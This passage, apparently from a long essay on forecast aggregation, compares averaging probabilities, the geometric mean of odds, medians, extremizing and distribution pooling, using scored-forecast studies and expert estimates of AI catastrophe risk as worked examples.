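| Geometric mean of odds | 28.7% | 28.7% |

The geometric mean of odds is the same whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling, because evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by four also multiplies their geometric mean by four. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) call it "very compelling" in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, and credit Genest and Zidek with showing that, under a few structural conditions, the geometric pool is the only formula that has it. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) contains a similar theorem for continuous quantities.

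The property is less compelling if one forecaster is right and the official is trying to work out which, because the discovery is then also evidence about the forecasters. The one who put the risk at 50% had implicitly given the discovery a probability about 2.4 times as high as the other had, so the official should now give that forecaster about 2.4 times as much weight as the other. Averaging 3.9% and 80% with these new weights gives 57.8%, the same as pooling first, so averaging is inconsistent only if the official leaves the weights unchanged after the discovery.

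Averaging can also make events dependent when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two unrelated accidents a 10% chance, and another gives each a 50% chance. The first then puts the chance of both accidents at 1%, and the second puts it at 25%. The averages are 30% for each accident and 13% for both, although two independent 30% risks would both occur only 9% of the time. Allard and colleagues agree with Genest and Zidek that a pooling formula doesn't need to preserve independence. If one of the forecasters is right, the dependence makes sense, because one accident would be evidence that the more pessimistic forecaster is right.

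Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling (averaging probabilities) can be justified as a fair way for a group to reach a collective opinion, but not as a good way to find the truth. They think geometric pooling and multiplying odds can be justified on epistemic grounds, depending on what information the group's members have. Their verdict on averaging seems too harsh when the numbers come from rival models and one of the models is right, since averaging then follows from the laws of probability. It is more reasonable for a panel whose members have each already considered the rival models.

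### Averaging well-calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that the average of several well-calibrated forecasts generally isn't well calibrated. Tammet and colleagues and Allard and colleagues both cite this result. Unless the forecasters always agree, their average is underconfident.

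For example, suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each of two forecasters has an independent clue that is correct 80% of the time. Each forecaster is well calibrated and says either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. When both say 20%, it happens 6% of the time.

The general reason is that averaging cancels some of the variation in the forecasts without weakening their connection to the outcome. If the outcome is counted as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a well-calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. The average forecast's covariance with the outcome is the mean of the individual covariances, but its variance is smaller than the mean of the individual variances. In a straight-line fit, the event's frequency therefore rises by more than one percentage point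 for each point the average forecast rises, and by about 1.5 points in the example.

The Cambridge case is consistent with this. Each number there is reliable only when the question is about the right city, so neither source is well calibrated over all questions.

The geometric mean of odds also turns two forecasts of 80% into 80%, so it doesn't solve the problem. Extremizing the result can help, but underconfidence means staying too close to the prior, which for a rare event may be far below 50%. Without knowing the prior, the official can't tell whether 25.5% is too high or too low.

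### Matching the formula to a scoring rule

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) links each formula to a way of grading forecasts. The penalty under the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and under the logarithmic score it is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

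The official could simply pick one of the two forecasters at random. Neyman and Roughgarden ask which single forecast guarantees the biggest improvement on that, whatever happens. Under the Brier score it is the average, and under the logarithmic score it is the geometric mean of odds. These are the penalties for the official, with lower numbers being better:

| | Catastrophe happens | It doesn't happen |
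|---|---|---|
| Brier score, random pick | 0.615 | 0.125 |
| Brier score, forecast of 25.5% | 0.555 | 0.065 |
| Logarithmic score, random pick | 2.649 | 0.352 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast of 9.1% | 2.393 | 0.096 |

In both cases, the average improves the Brier score by 0.060 and the geometric mean improves the logarithmic score by 0.256. Under each score, any other forecast would do worse in at least one case.

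Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but almost the same under the Brier score. It makes sense to apply the same judgement when choosing a pooling formula. But the guarantee only compares the pooled forecast with picking a forecaster at random. It would hold even if both forecasters were hopeless, so it is no evidence that either formula gets close to the truth.

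### Outliers and the median

A single unusual estimate affects the two formulas very differently. With ten forecasters, the average probability is always at least a tenth of the highest estimate, however low the other nine are. The geometric mean of odds has no such minimum, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

The median, or middle estimate, is a third option. Half the panel is at or above it and half at or below, so it depends only on the order of the estimates and ignores how far away the extreme ones are. This is how the three methods treat some panels of ten:

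| Nine estimates | Tenth estimate | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in a trillion | 9% | 0.87% | 10% |
| 10% | 0 | 9% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 1% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100 million |

In the second row, one sceptic cuts the geometric mean to less than a tenth of the probability everyone else gives. This is a realistic problem for AI risk, because the tournament's superforecasters gave estimates that spanned eleven orders of magnitude. On a panel of ten, each time the lowest estimate falls by another ten orders of magnitude, the geometric mean falls by about one. The average is instead sensitive to very high estimates, and in the last row one person raises it to a million times the probability the other nine give.

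Allard and colleagues suggest avoiding zeros by limiting all probabilities to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%. That may work in geology, but it is a bad choice for extinction forecasts, because many superforecasters gave probabilities far below 0.1%, and the limit would raise them all to 0.1%.

The last row comes from a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favour of averaging. The commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance that randomly chosen numbers will win a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and one says 10%, so anyone who averages the answers will conclude that tickets are well worth buying.

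Another commenter replied with a case where the same numbers have a different explanation. Ten people estimate the probability that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says 10%. In this case the tenth person is the one worth listening to, and no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

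Of the three methods, the median is the least affected by a few careless answers. If fewer than half of the panel are wrong, the median stays within the range of the other forecasters' answers. For an odd number of forecasters, the median is also the same whether one ranks probabilities or log-odds, and whether one updates before or after pooling.

The median can change sharply when a panel is closely divided. Suppose five of nine forecasters say 0.1% and four say 50%, so the median is 0.1%. If one forecaster switches from 0.1% to 50%, the median jumps to 50%, while the average rises from 22.3% to 27.8% and the geometric mean of odds from 2.1% to 4.4%. With only two forecasters, there is no middle estimate, and the usual convention of averaging the two would give the official 25.5% again.

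### The argument over which to use by default

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds cite its record on scored questions and its consistency under updating. They also argue that averaging probabilities discards information from well-informed sceptics. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it one in 1,000. The average is 5.05%. If the insider had instead said one in 10,000, it would be 5.005%, so a tenfold difference in the insider's estimate barely changes the average. The probability implied by the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

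*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean of odds breaks the laws of probability. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, which adds up to 97.4% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third, which adds up to 100%. The median does worse than either, giving each event 25%, for a total of 75%.

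A commenter suggested rescaling the three figures to add up to 100%, as geometric pooling does when applied to all three outcomes together. The essay's author replied that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C. It would be 32.5% if they hadn't and 33.3% if they had. This defect is small here, but in the earlier example with extinction and loss of control, it cut a 50% risk to 21.9%.

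The essay also disputes that an extreme probability is a sign of strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, even though the first gave that sequence a far more extreme probability.

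Another commenter countered with a simulation in which extreme forecasts do come from better-informed people. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert reports the probability at a random moment, without knowing how much news is still to come. Later reports use more information and tend to be further from 50%. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. The essay's author, who had written that averaging log-odds is never reasonable, praised the model for giving compelling reasons to do it.

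The two examples are compatible because a forecast's distance from the prior is what suggests strong evidence. In the simulation the prior is 50%, so the extreme forecasts are the informed ones. In the coin example the prior is about one in a million, so the 10% forecast would be the informed one. For AI catastrophe, people disagree about the prior itself. Someone who starts from humanity's long record of surviving new technologies will think a 50% estimate needs special evidence, while someone who expects a more capable species to displace a less capable one will think the same of a 0.01% estimate.

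A third commenter defended the geometric mean because forecasters might know the true log-odds apart from random errors. The essay's author replied that the geometric mean still wouldn't be exact. Even with only one forecaster, the best estimate isn't the reported number, because errors that are symmetrical in log-odds are lopsided in probability. The commenter agreed, but noted that the errors cancel out as the number of forecasters grows, so the average of the log-odds approaches the truth while the average of the probabilities doesn't.

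These arguments suggest using different formulas for different kinds of disagreement. Averaging probabilities suits rival models or worldviews, while the geometric mean of odds suits people who share an outlook and much of their evidence but whose answers differ because of noise. In that second case, the median is a good substitute if some answers are zero or careless.

Estimates of AI catastrophe involve both kinds of disagreement. In the 2023 experiment, the sceptics and the concerned experts still disagreed after weeks of discussion, and the remaining gap looks more like two worldviews than noise. One could therefore take the median within each group and average the two medians. If each group is equally likely to be right, the average is 10.1%. If the sceptics have an 80% chance of being right, the weighted average is 4.1%, while the geometric mean of odds with the same weights is 0.35%.

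## What scored forecasts show about the two averages

Analysts can test the two formulas by pooling forecasts made before a question's answer was known and then scoring the results. On ordinary questions, mostly about politics and world events, the geometric mean of odds usually scores slightly better than the average of the probabilities. But the choice between them often matters less than how much weight each forecaster gets. Few of the tests involve probabilities as small as many of those given for AI catastrophe.

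### Tests on ordinary questions

In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions and found that the two averages performed about equally well. This is unsurprising because the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%. When forecasts stay between 10% and 90%, the two averages are usually within three percentage points of each other.

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used a much larger set of forecasts, made by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. The geometric mean of odds had a better (lower) Brier score than the average or the median, and an adjusted version of it, described below, did better still. In another set, 44 superforecasters predicted 123 events, of which 23 happened. Averaging their probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging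 their log-odds gave 0.128.

The largest public comparison uses 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. Typically several dozen people or more had answered each question. These are the scores when every forecast counts equally and when recent forecasts count for more:

| | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Logarithmic, equal weights | Logarithmic, recent forecasts favoured |
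|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.410 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds scores best in every column, but not by much. In the last column, its lead of 0.022 means it gave what happened a probability about 2% higher in relative terms, such as 51% instead of 50%. Favouring recent forecasts improves the average's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds.

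Tallinn's formula, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, did even better in an earlier run on about 850 Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.114. It did so by luck. Metaculus users had tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and the formula partly corrected this bias because it gives a lower figure than the geometric mean of odds whenever forecasters disagree. Its score got much worse when an analyst reversed every question so that yes became no, and it showed no advantage in a later rerun of the original test.

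A broader comparison found even smaller differences. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tried 21 methods on forecasts of whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate, and some of the same methods on two sets of geopolitical events. Within each set, the best and worst Brier scores differed by 0.01 to 0.04. The plain average was among the worst methods on all three sets, and the median also did poorly on at least one measure in each. But averaging log-odds was mostly mediocre on the replication forecasts, so this study doesn't confirm the Metaculus ranking.

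*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) helps explain why simple averages are easy to beat. In geopolitical tournaments, simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduced bias and made better use of information spread across the forecasters.

### How extremizing works

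Satopää and colleagues' adjustment is called extremizing because it moves a pooled probability away from 50%. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. The geometric mean of their odds is 2.41 to 1, or 70.7%. Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1. With *d* = 1.5, they become 3.74 to 1, or 78.9%.

Raising the odds to the power *d* is the same as multiplying the log-odds by *d*, which is called the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 moves the result towards 50%.

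Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale push the average towards the middle. Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and three people estimate its odds. One is right, one is ten times too low and one is ten times too high. Their probabilities are 1%, 0.1% and 9.2%, which average 3.4%. The median and the geometric mean of odds both still give 1%, so this reason applies mainly to the average of the probabilities.

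The other reason applies to all three methods. Someone who knows they have only part of the evidence will sensibly give a cautious forecast. If several people with different evidence all lean the same way, the group has reason to be more confident than any one of them. In the earlier example of two forecasters with independent clues, both said 80% but the event happened 94% of the time. Extremizing 80% by a factor of 2 gives that 94%. If both had seen the same clue, 80% would have been right and the correct factor would have been 1.

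The right extremizing factor therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters have in common. Teams of superforecasters in geopolitical tournaments often needed little or no extremizing, probably because they were well informed and had already shared what they knew. The same would apply to AI researchers who have read the same arguments for years.

### Choosing the factor

For the 69 geopolitical events, the best factor was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online summary of the study. That range is very wide when the starting probability is low. The official's two forecasters, at 1% and 50%, have a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 9.1%, and extremizing gives:

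| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 1.161 | 6.5% |
| 1.73 | 1.8% |
| 3.921 | 0.012% |

The last figure is more than 500 times lower than the second, though both factors come from the same study.

*Aggregating forecasts* also points out that the researchers fitted the factor to the data at hand. Anyone who tries many factors on questions with known answers will find one that fits those questions, including their chance outcomes. If most of the unlikely events on the list didn't happen, a large factor will score well even if the forecasters were well calibrated. Choosing the factor on one set of questions and testing it on another guards against this.

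On Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A factor of 1.55, chosen with hindsight, improved both scores, to 0.111 and 0.350.

Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, so it requires no fitting. It is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.62 for ten and close to 1.73 for large groups. On Metaculus it scored 0.111 and 0.351, almost as well as the factor chosen with hindsight, which is good evidence that extremizing can help for reasons other than overfitting. But their proof assumes that each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the last, and it concerns averages of quantities, so applying the factor to log-odds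 is an extrapolation. Metaculus forecasters were also underconfident in earlier years, so the same factor may help less now that they are better calibrated.

Hanea and colleagues had similar success with a different form of extremizing. They averaged the probabilities and then applied an S-shaped curve that leaves 50% unchanged. This method was among the best on at least three of four measures in every set, but they too chose the curve's steepness using the known answers. The curve that suited the replication forecasts is unsuitable for AI catastrophe because it would turn the official's average of 25.5% into 2.7%, and 10% into 0.01%.

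Hanea and colleagues suggest that extremizing worked because the plain average was already on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. Being on the correct side of 50% is too easy a test for rare events. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, any forecast below 50% will be on the correct side 95% of the time, but cutting the forecast from 5% to 0.5% would still be a serious error.

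### Extremizing away from what?

Ordinary extremizing treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that the pooled forecast should instead move away from the base rate, meaning how often such events happen overall. If *L* is the average of the forecasters' log-odds and *L*₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, the extremized log-odds are

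*L*₀ + *d* × (*L* − *L*₀).

With a base rate of 50%, *L*₀ is zero and this is ordinary extremizing. For rare events, the change can reverse the direction of the adjustment. With the factor of 1.29 for two forecasters, the official's 9.1% falls to 4.9% if the base rate is 50%, but rises to 16.4% if it is 1% and to 27.8% if it is 0.1%.

The Metaculus data support using the base rate. About 36% of the questions resolved as yes, and moving the forecasts away from 36% instead of 50% improved the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106. This overstates the benefit in practice because nobody knew the exact percentage when the forecasts were made, although it had been fairly stable. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and people disagree about its base rate, so the official can't tell whether extremizing should raise or lower the estimate.

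The opposite adjustment, anti-extremizing, can also be right. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when to use each. For example, if forecasters exaggerate the strength of their evidence, the pooled forecast should move back towards the base rate. For AI risk, a default factor can't replace a judgement about whether the panel is overconfident.

### Pooling forecasts from language models

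Language models now produce enough forecasts to test pooling on a large scale. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a project that scores models' predictions of real events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. Within each group they found the most accurate model, then checked whether the pooled forecasts of any two weaker models could match it. There were 1,121 such pairs.

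They tried the two standard formulas, and also versions that learned a weight for each model from half of the questions before being graded on the other half. The table shows how often a pair's pooled forecast had a Brier score at least as good as the models being compared:

| | As good as both members | As good as the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61.5% | 4.6% |
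| Average, learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |

With equal weights, the average scored slightly better, the reverse of the Metaculus result. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the best model's score a little more often (33.5% of pairs compared with 30.8%), so the two performed about equally well. Learning the weights made far more difference than the choice of formula.

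The learned average's large lead comes from a comparison that isn't purely between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. Its weights don't have to add up to 1, so it can turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%, while the log-odds version leaves them at 50% whatever the weights. The learned average can therefore more easily correct models that give "yes" too high a probability, although Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models doesn't generally explain the gains from pooling. They also fitted and graded everything with the Brier score, which in theory favours averaging probabilities.

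Averaging more models didn't reliably help. The learned average matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups using pairs, 12 using sets of three, and 11 using sets of four or five.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Learned weights require a record of past answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to build one for human experts. The analyst asks them seed questions, which come from the same field as the real questions but have answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts usually estimate quantities, giving a low, middle and high value for each. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

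Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated percentages were right. With 20 seed questions, about two answers should fall outside the expert's ranges. If ten do, the score is close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 140,000 times. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by making every range very wide. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

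Researchers test performance weights out of sample by calculating them from some seed questions and grading the pooled answers on others. Hanea and colleagues say that such studies have found performance weights to be more accurate, better calibrated and more informative than equal weights. But all of this evidence concerns quantities, such as a price or a concentration. Probabilities of events need many more seed questions, because a single yes-or-no outcome is little evidence of whether 20% was a good forecast.

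Hanea and colleagues looked for easier substitutes, including a quiz on statistics and research methods. Quiz scores had a weak but statistically significant correlation with accuracy. The researchers were not sure that weighting by such substitutes was worth the extra effort.

Seed questions that test the right skill are hard to find for AI catastrophe. Predicting benchmark scores tests knowledge of AI progress, but not the ability to judge what a much more capable system would do or whether people could stop it.

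### Why small probabilities are so hard to test

The scored questions described above mostly concern events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. In the sets used by Hanea and colleagues, between 19% and 52% of the events happened. The Metaculus comparison used a scale that stopped at 1% and 99%, so it can't show how any formula handles a forecast of one in a million.

Neyman uses hurricanes to show why such differences matter. A city might reasonably ignore a 0.1% chance that a major hurricane is about to strike, but make serious preparations at 1% and order people to leave at 10%.

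Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and one of the two forecasters is right. Each event that happens favours the second forecaster by 10 to 1, because that forecaster thought it ten times as likely. Each event that doesn't happen favours the first by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1.

Adding up evidence is easier with logarithms. If the true probability is 1%, the average evidence from each question, in natural logarithms, is

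0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141.

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.00, so reaching it takes about 3.00/0.0141, or 213 questions. If the true probability is 0.1%, the average evidence per question is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.0067,

and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 445 questions. These are averages, and luck can make the number larger or smaller. The events also have to be independent. Hundreds of questions about the same few AI companies would provide much less evidence.

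Differences between small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. If the true probability is 1%, always saying 0.1% increases the penalty by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, per question, which adds up to 0.081 over 1,000 questions. Saying 50% instead of 60% about a single event that then happens increases it by 0.09. A formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and still get a better Brier score than its rival because it did slightly better on a few ordinary questions.

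The official's problem, where one forecaster says 1% and the other 50%, would be much easier to test. The two formulas give 25.5% and 9.1%, and by the same calculation, about 26 to 35 independent questions would distinguish them at 20 to 1. None of the comparisons above isolates questions with such extreme disagreement. The test would only show which formula worked for the kinds of events it covered, since people may disagree about elections for different reasons than they disagree about AI.

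### The 2022 tournament's short-range questions

The 2022 tournament is a more direct check, because the same people forecast both near-term events and existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On these questions, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

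Individual forecasters nevertheless did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would also have an excellent record on human extinction for as long as no extinction occurred.

Pooling couldn't fix errors that both groups shared. Before AI achieved a gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had put the probability at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Averaging these gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%, so the result would have been very unlikely under either pooled forecast.

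The experts did better on all four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Faster progress in language models affected all of these outcomes, so they are not independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A single outcome favours the experts by between two and four to one, and the combined evidence is probably closer to that than to 65 to 1. The evidence is also about who understood the pace of AI progress, which is only one part of the disagreement over catastrophe.

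The institute found no detectable relation between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risk, but its test was fairly weak. With at most 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to detect, and 38 questions measure each person's accuracy only roughly. A weak relation could therefore exist. Still, the results give no reason to weight either worried or unworried participants more heavily.

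More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Forecasting smaller harms

Forecasters can't learn from repeated extinctions, so another option is to forecast smaller disasters as well. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project that Harford describes, uses AI systems to estimate the chance that AI will cause harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting accuracy, is involved.

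The AI systems' forecasts for the largest disaster were less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked its panel of human experts about a smaller AI harm event as well as catastrophe. The panel's medians for catastrophe were 0.08% to 1% by 2030 and 1% to 5% by 2050, depending on the speed of AI progress, so the two projects broadly agree. That agreement is weak evidence if the AI systems learned from published human forecasts.

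People can observe smaller harms and grade forecasts of them. If disasters that kill a thousand people turn out to be much more common than predicted, the forecasters probably underestimated something that also matters for larger disasters.

Getting from there to a probability of catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity causes about 800,000 times as many deaths as one that kills a thousand people. The larger disaster is about 800,000 times rarer if frequency falls in proportion to size, but only about 900 times rarer if frequency falls with the square root of size. A good record on small harms can't show which assumption is right, and an AI system that seized control might cause a catastrophe without a series of smaller disasters first.

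## Combining whole distributions instead of single numbers

The official's two forecasters each gave one best guess, but people are often unsure of their own figures, as Tallinn's range shows. A *distribution* records this uncertainty by spreading 100% of a person's confidence, or weight, over the possible values of the risk. The official can then pool the distributions instead of the best guesses.

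### What a distribution over a probability means

A probability already expresses uncertainty, but it makes sense to be uncertain about the probability too when the risk depends on a fact that nobody knows yet. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on chance events that no research could predict. The second thinks advanced AI will turn out to be either easy to control, with a 1% risk, or hard to control, with a 99% risk, and considers both equally likely. The first researcher's distribution has all its weight at 50%, while the second's has half at 1% and half at 99%.

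The probability of a single event depends only on the mean of the distribution. By the law of total probability, the second researcher's figure is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 99%, or 50%, the same as the first's. But only the second researcher expects that finding out how hard AI is to control would settle the question. The shape of the distribution also matters when people take the same unknown risk repeatedly.

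A distribution is only informative if readers can tell which unknown fact it describes. Anyone can restate a 10% risk as equal chances that the risk is 9% or 11%, or that it is 0% or 20%. Someone who gives a range of 1% to 50% should be able to name something they could learn that would move their estimate towards 1% or towards 50%.

### Turning a range into a distribution

A range of 1% to 50% doesn't determine a mean. If the weight is spread evenly on an ordinary scale, the stretch from 1% to 2% gets as much as the stretch from 41% to 42%, and the mean is 25.5%. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1% to 2% gets as much as the stretch from 20% to 40%, because both are a doubling. For a range from *a* to *b*, the mean is then

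(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*) = (0.50 − 0.01) / ln 50 = 0.125,

or 12.5%. The median of this distribution is 7.1%, so Tallinn's 7% is its middle value, not its mean.

The ends of a range may not be absolute limits. If 1% and 50% mark the middle 90% of the weight, 5% of the weight lies below 1% and 5% lies above 50%. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, for quantities that span orders of magnitude. For a probability, it gives some weight to impossible values above 100%, which an analyst has to cap at 100%. A bell curve in log-odds avoids this problem because it only gives weight to values between 0% and 100%.

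| How to read "1% to 50%" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight, even on a logarithmic scale | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Middle 90% of a lognormal, capped | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| All the weight, even in log-odds | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Middle 90% of a bell curve in log-odds | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| All the weight, even on an ordinary scale | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Middle half of a bell curve in log-odds | 9.1% | 27.5% |

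The last row is for someone who thinks the right figure is as likely to be outside the range as inside it. Its mean is nearly twice the fourth row's, although the two curves have the same median and general shape.

Shortcuts that use only the two ends of a range hide these choices. For a range of 1% to 10%, averaging the ends gives 5.5%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the first method. Spreading the weight evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale gives a mean of 3.9%.

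Asking for a median as well as the two ends narrows the possible distributions. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) describes two common ways to fill in a distribution from a low, middle and high value, which are to fit a standard curve or to add as little information as possible beyond the stated values. Suppose someone gives 1%, 7% and 50% as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Spreading the weight evenly within each interval gives a mean of 18.4% on an ordinary scale and 14.8% on a logarithmic scale that starts at 0.01%. The choice of scale now changes the mean by about a quarter, whereas it doubled the mean when only the two ends were given.

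### Wider ranges have higher means

Widening a distribution on a logarithmic scale raises its mean even if its median stays the same. For a lognormal, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the risk's natural logarithm. If the middle 90% of the distribution extends a factor of *k* on either side of the median, σ is ln(*k*)/1.645. A factor of ten makes the mean 2.7 times the median, and a factor of a hundred makes it about 50 times the median.

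Suppose two people both have a median of 0.1%. One has a 90% range of 0.01% to 1% and a mean of 0.27%. The other has a range of 0.001% to 10% and a mean of 5%. The second person gives more probability to both very low and very high risks, but their effects on the mean don't cancel out. Values below the median can lower the mean by at most 0.1 percentage points, while high values can raise it by several.

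The mean of 5% is too high because the distribution includes impossible probabilities above 100%. Only 0.7% of the weight lies above 100%, but capping those values at 100% halves the mean to 2.5%. About three-quarters of the capped mean comes from the 5% of the weight above a risk of 10%. The mean therefore depends mostly on the top of the distribution, where a small change in the assumed shape can have a large effect.

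Before applying such a multiplier, an analyst has to know whether the original figure is already a mean. If someone says 0.1% after allowing for the chance that the danger is much greater, 0.1% is their mean, and multiplying it by 50 because they are very unsure would count their uncertainty twice.

### Mixtures and quantile averages

There are two simple ways to average the forecasters' distributions. Suppose the official's first forecaster spreads their weight evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the second between 40% and 60%. The two distributions' means are still 1% and 50%.

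A mixture averages the weights the forecasters give to each value, so half its weight lies between 0.5% and 1.5% and half between 40% and 60%. Quantile averaging averages the forecasters' values at each percentile. The two medians, 1% and 50%, average to 25.5%, and the two 95th percentiles, 1.45% and 59%, average to 30.2%. The result is a uniform distribution from 20.25% to 30.75%.

| | Mixture | Quantile average | Quantile average on a logarithmic scale |
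|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.6% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| Median | anything from 1.5% to 40% | 25.5% | 7.1% |
| 95th percentile | 58% | 30.2% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 25.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. The means match only if the analyst averages the quantiles on an ordinary scale, as the last column shows. Averaging their logarithms lowers the mean to 7%, much as taking the geometric mean lowers the result for single figures.

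When forecasters really disagree, the mixture keeps both views, so the official can see that the risk is probably either about 1% or about 50%. The quantile average instead puts all of its weight on values that both forecasters rule out. If they hold rival theories and one theory is right, the quantile average must be wrong about the size of the risk, even though its mean is correct.

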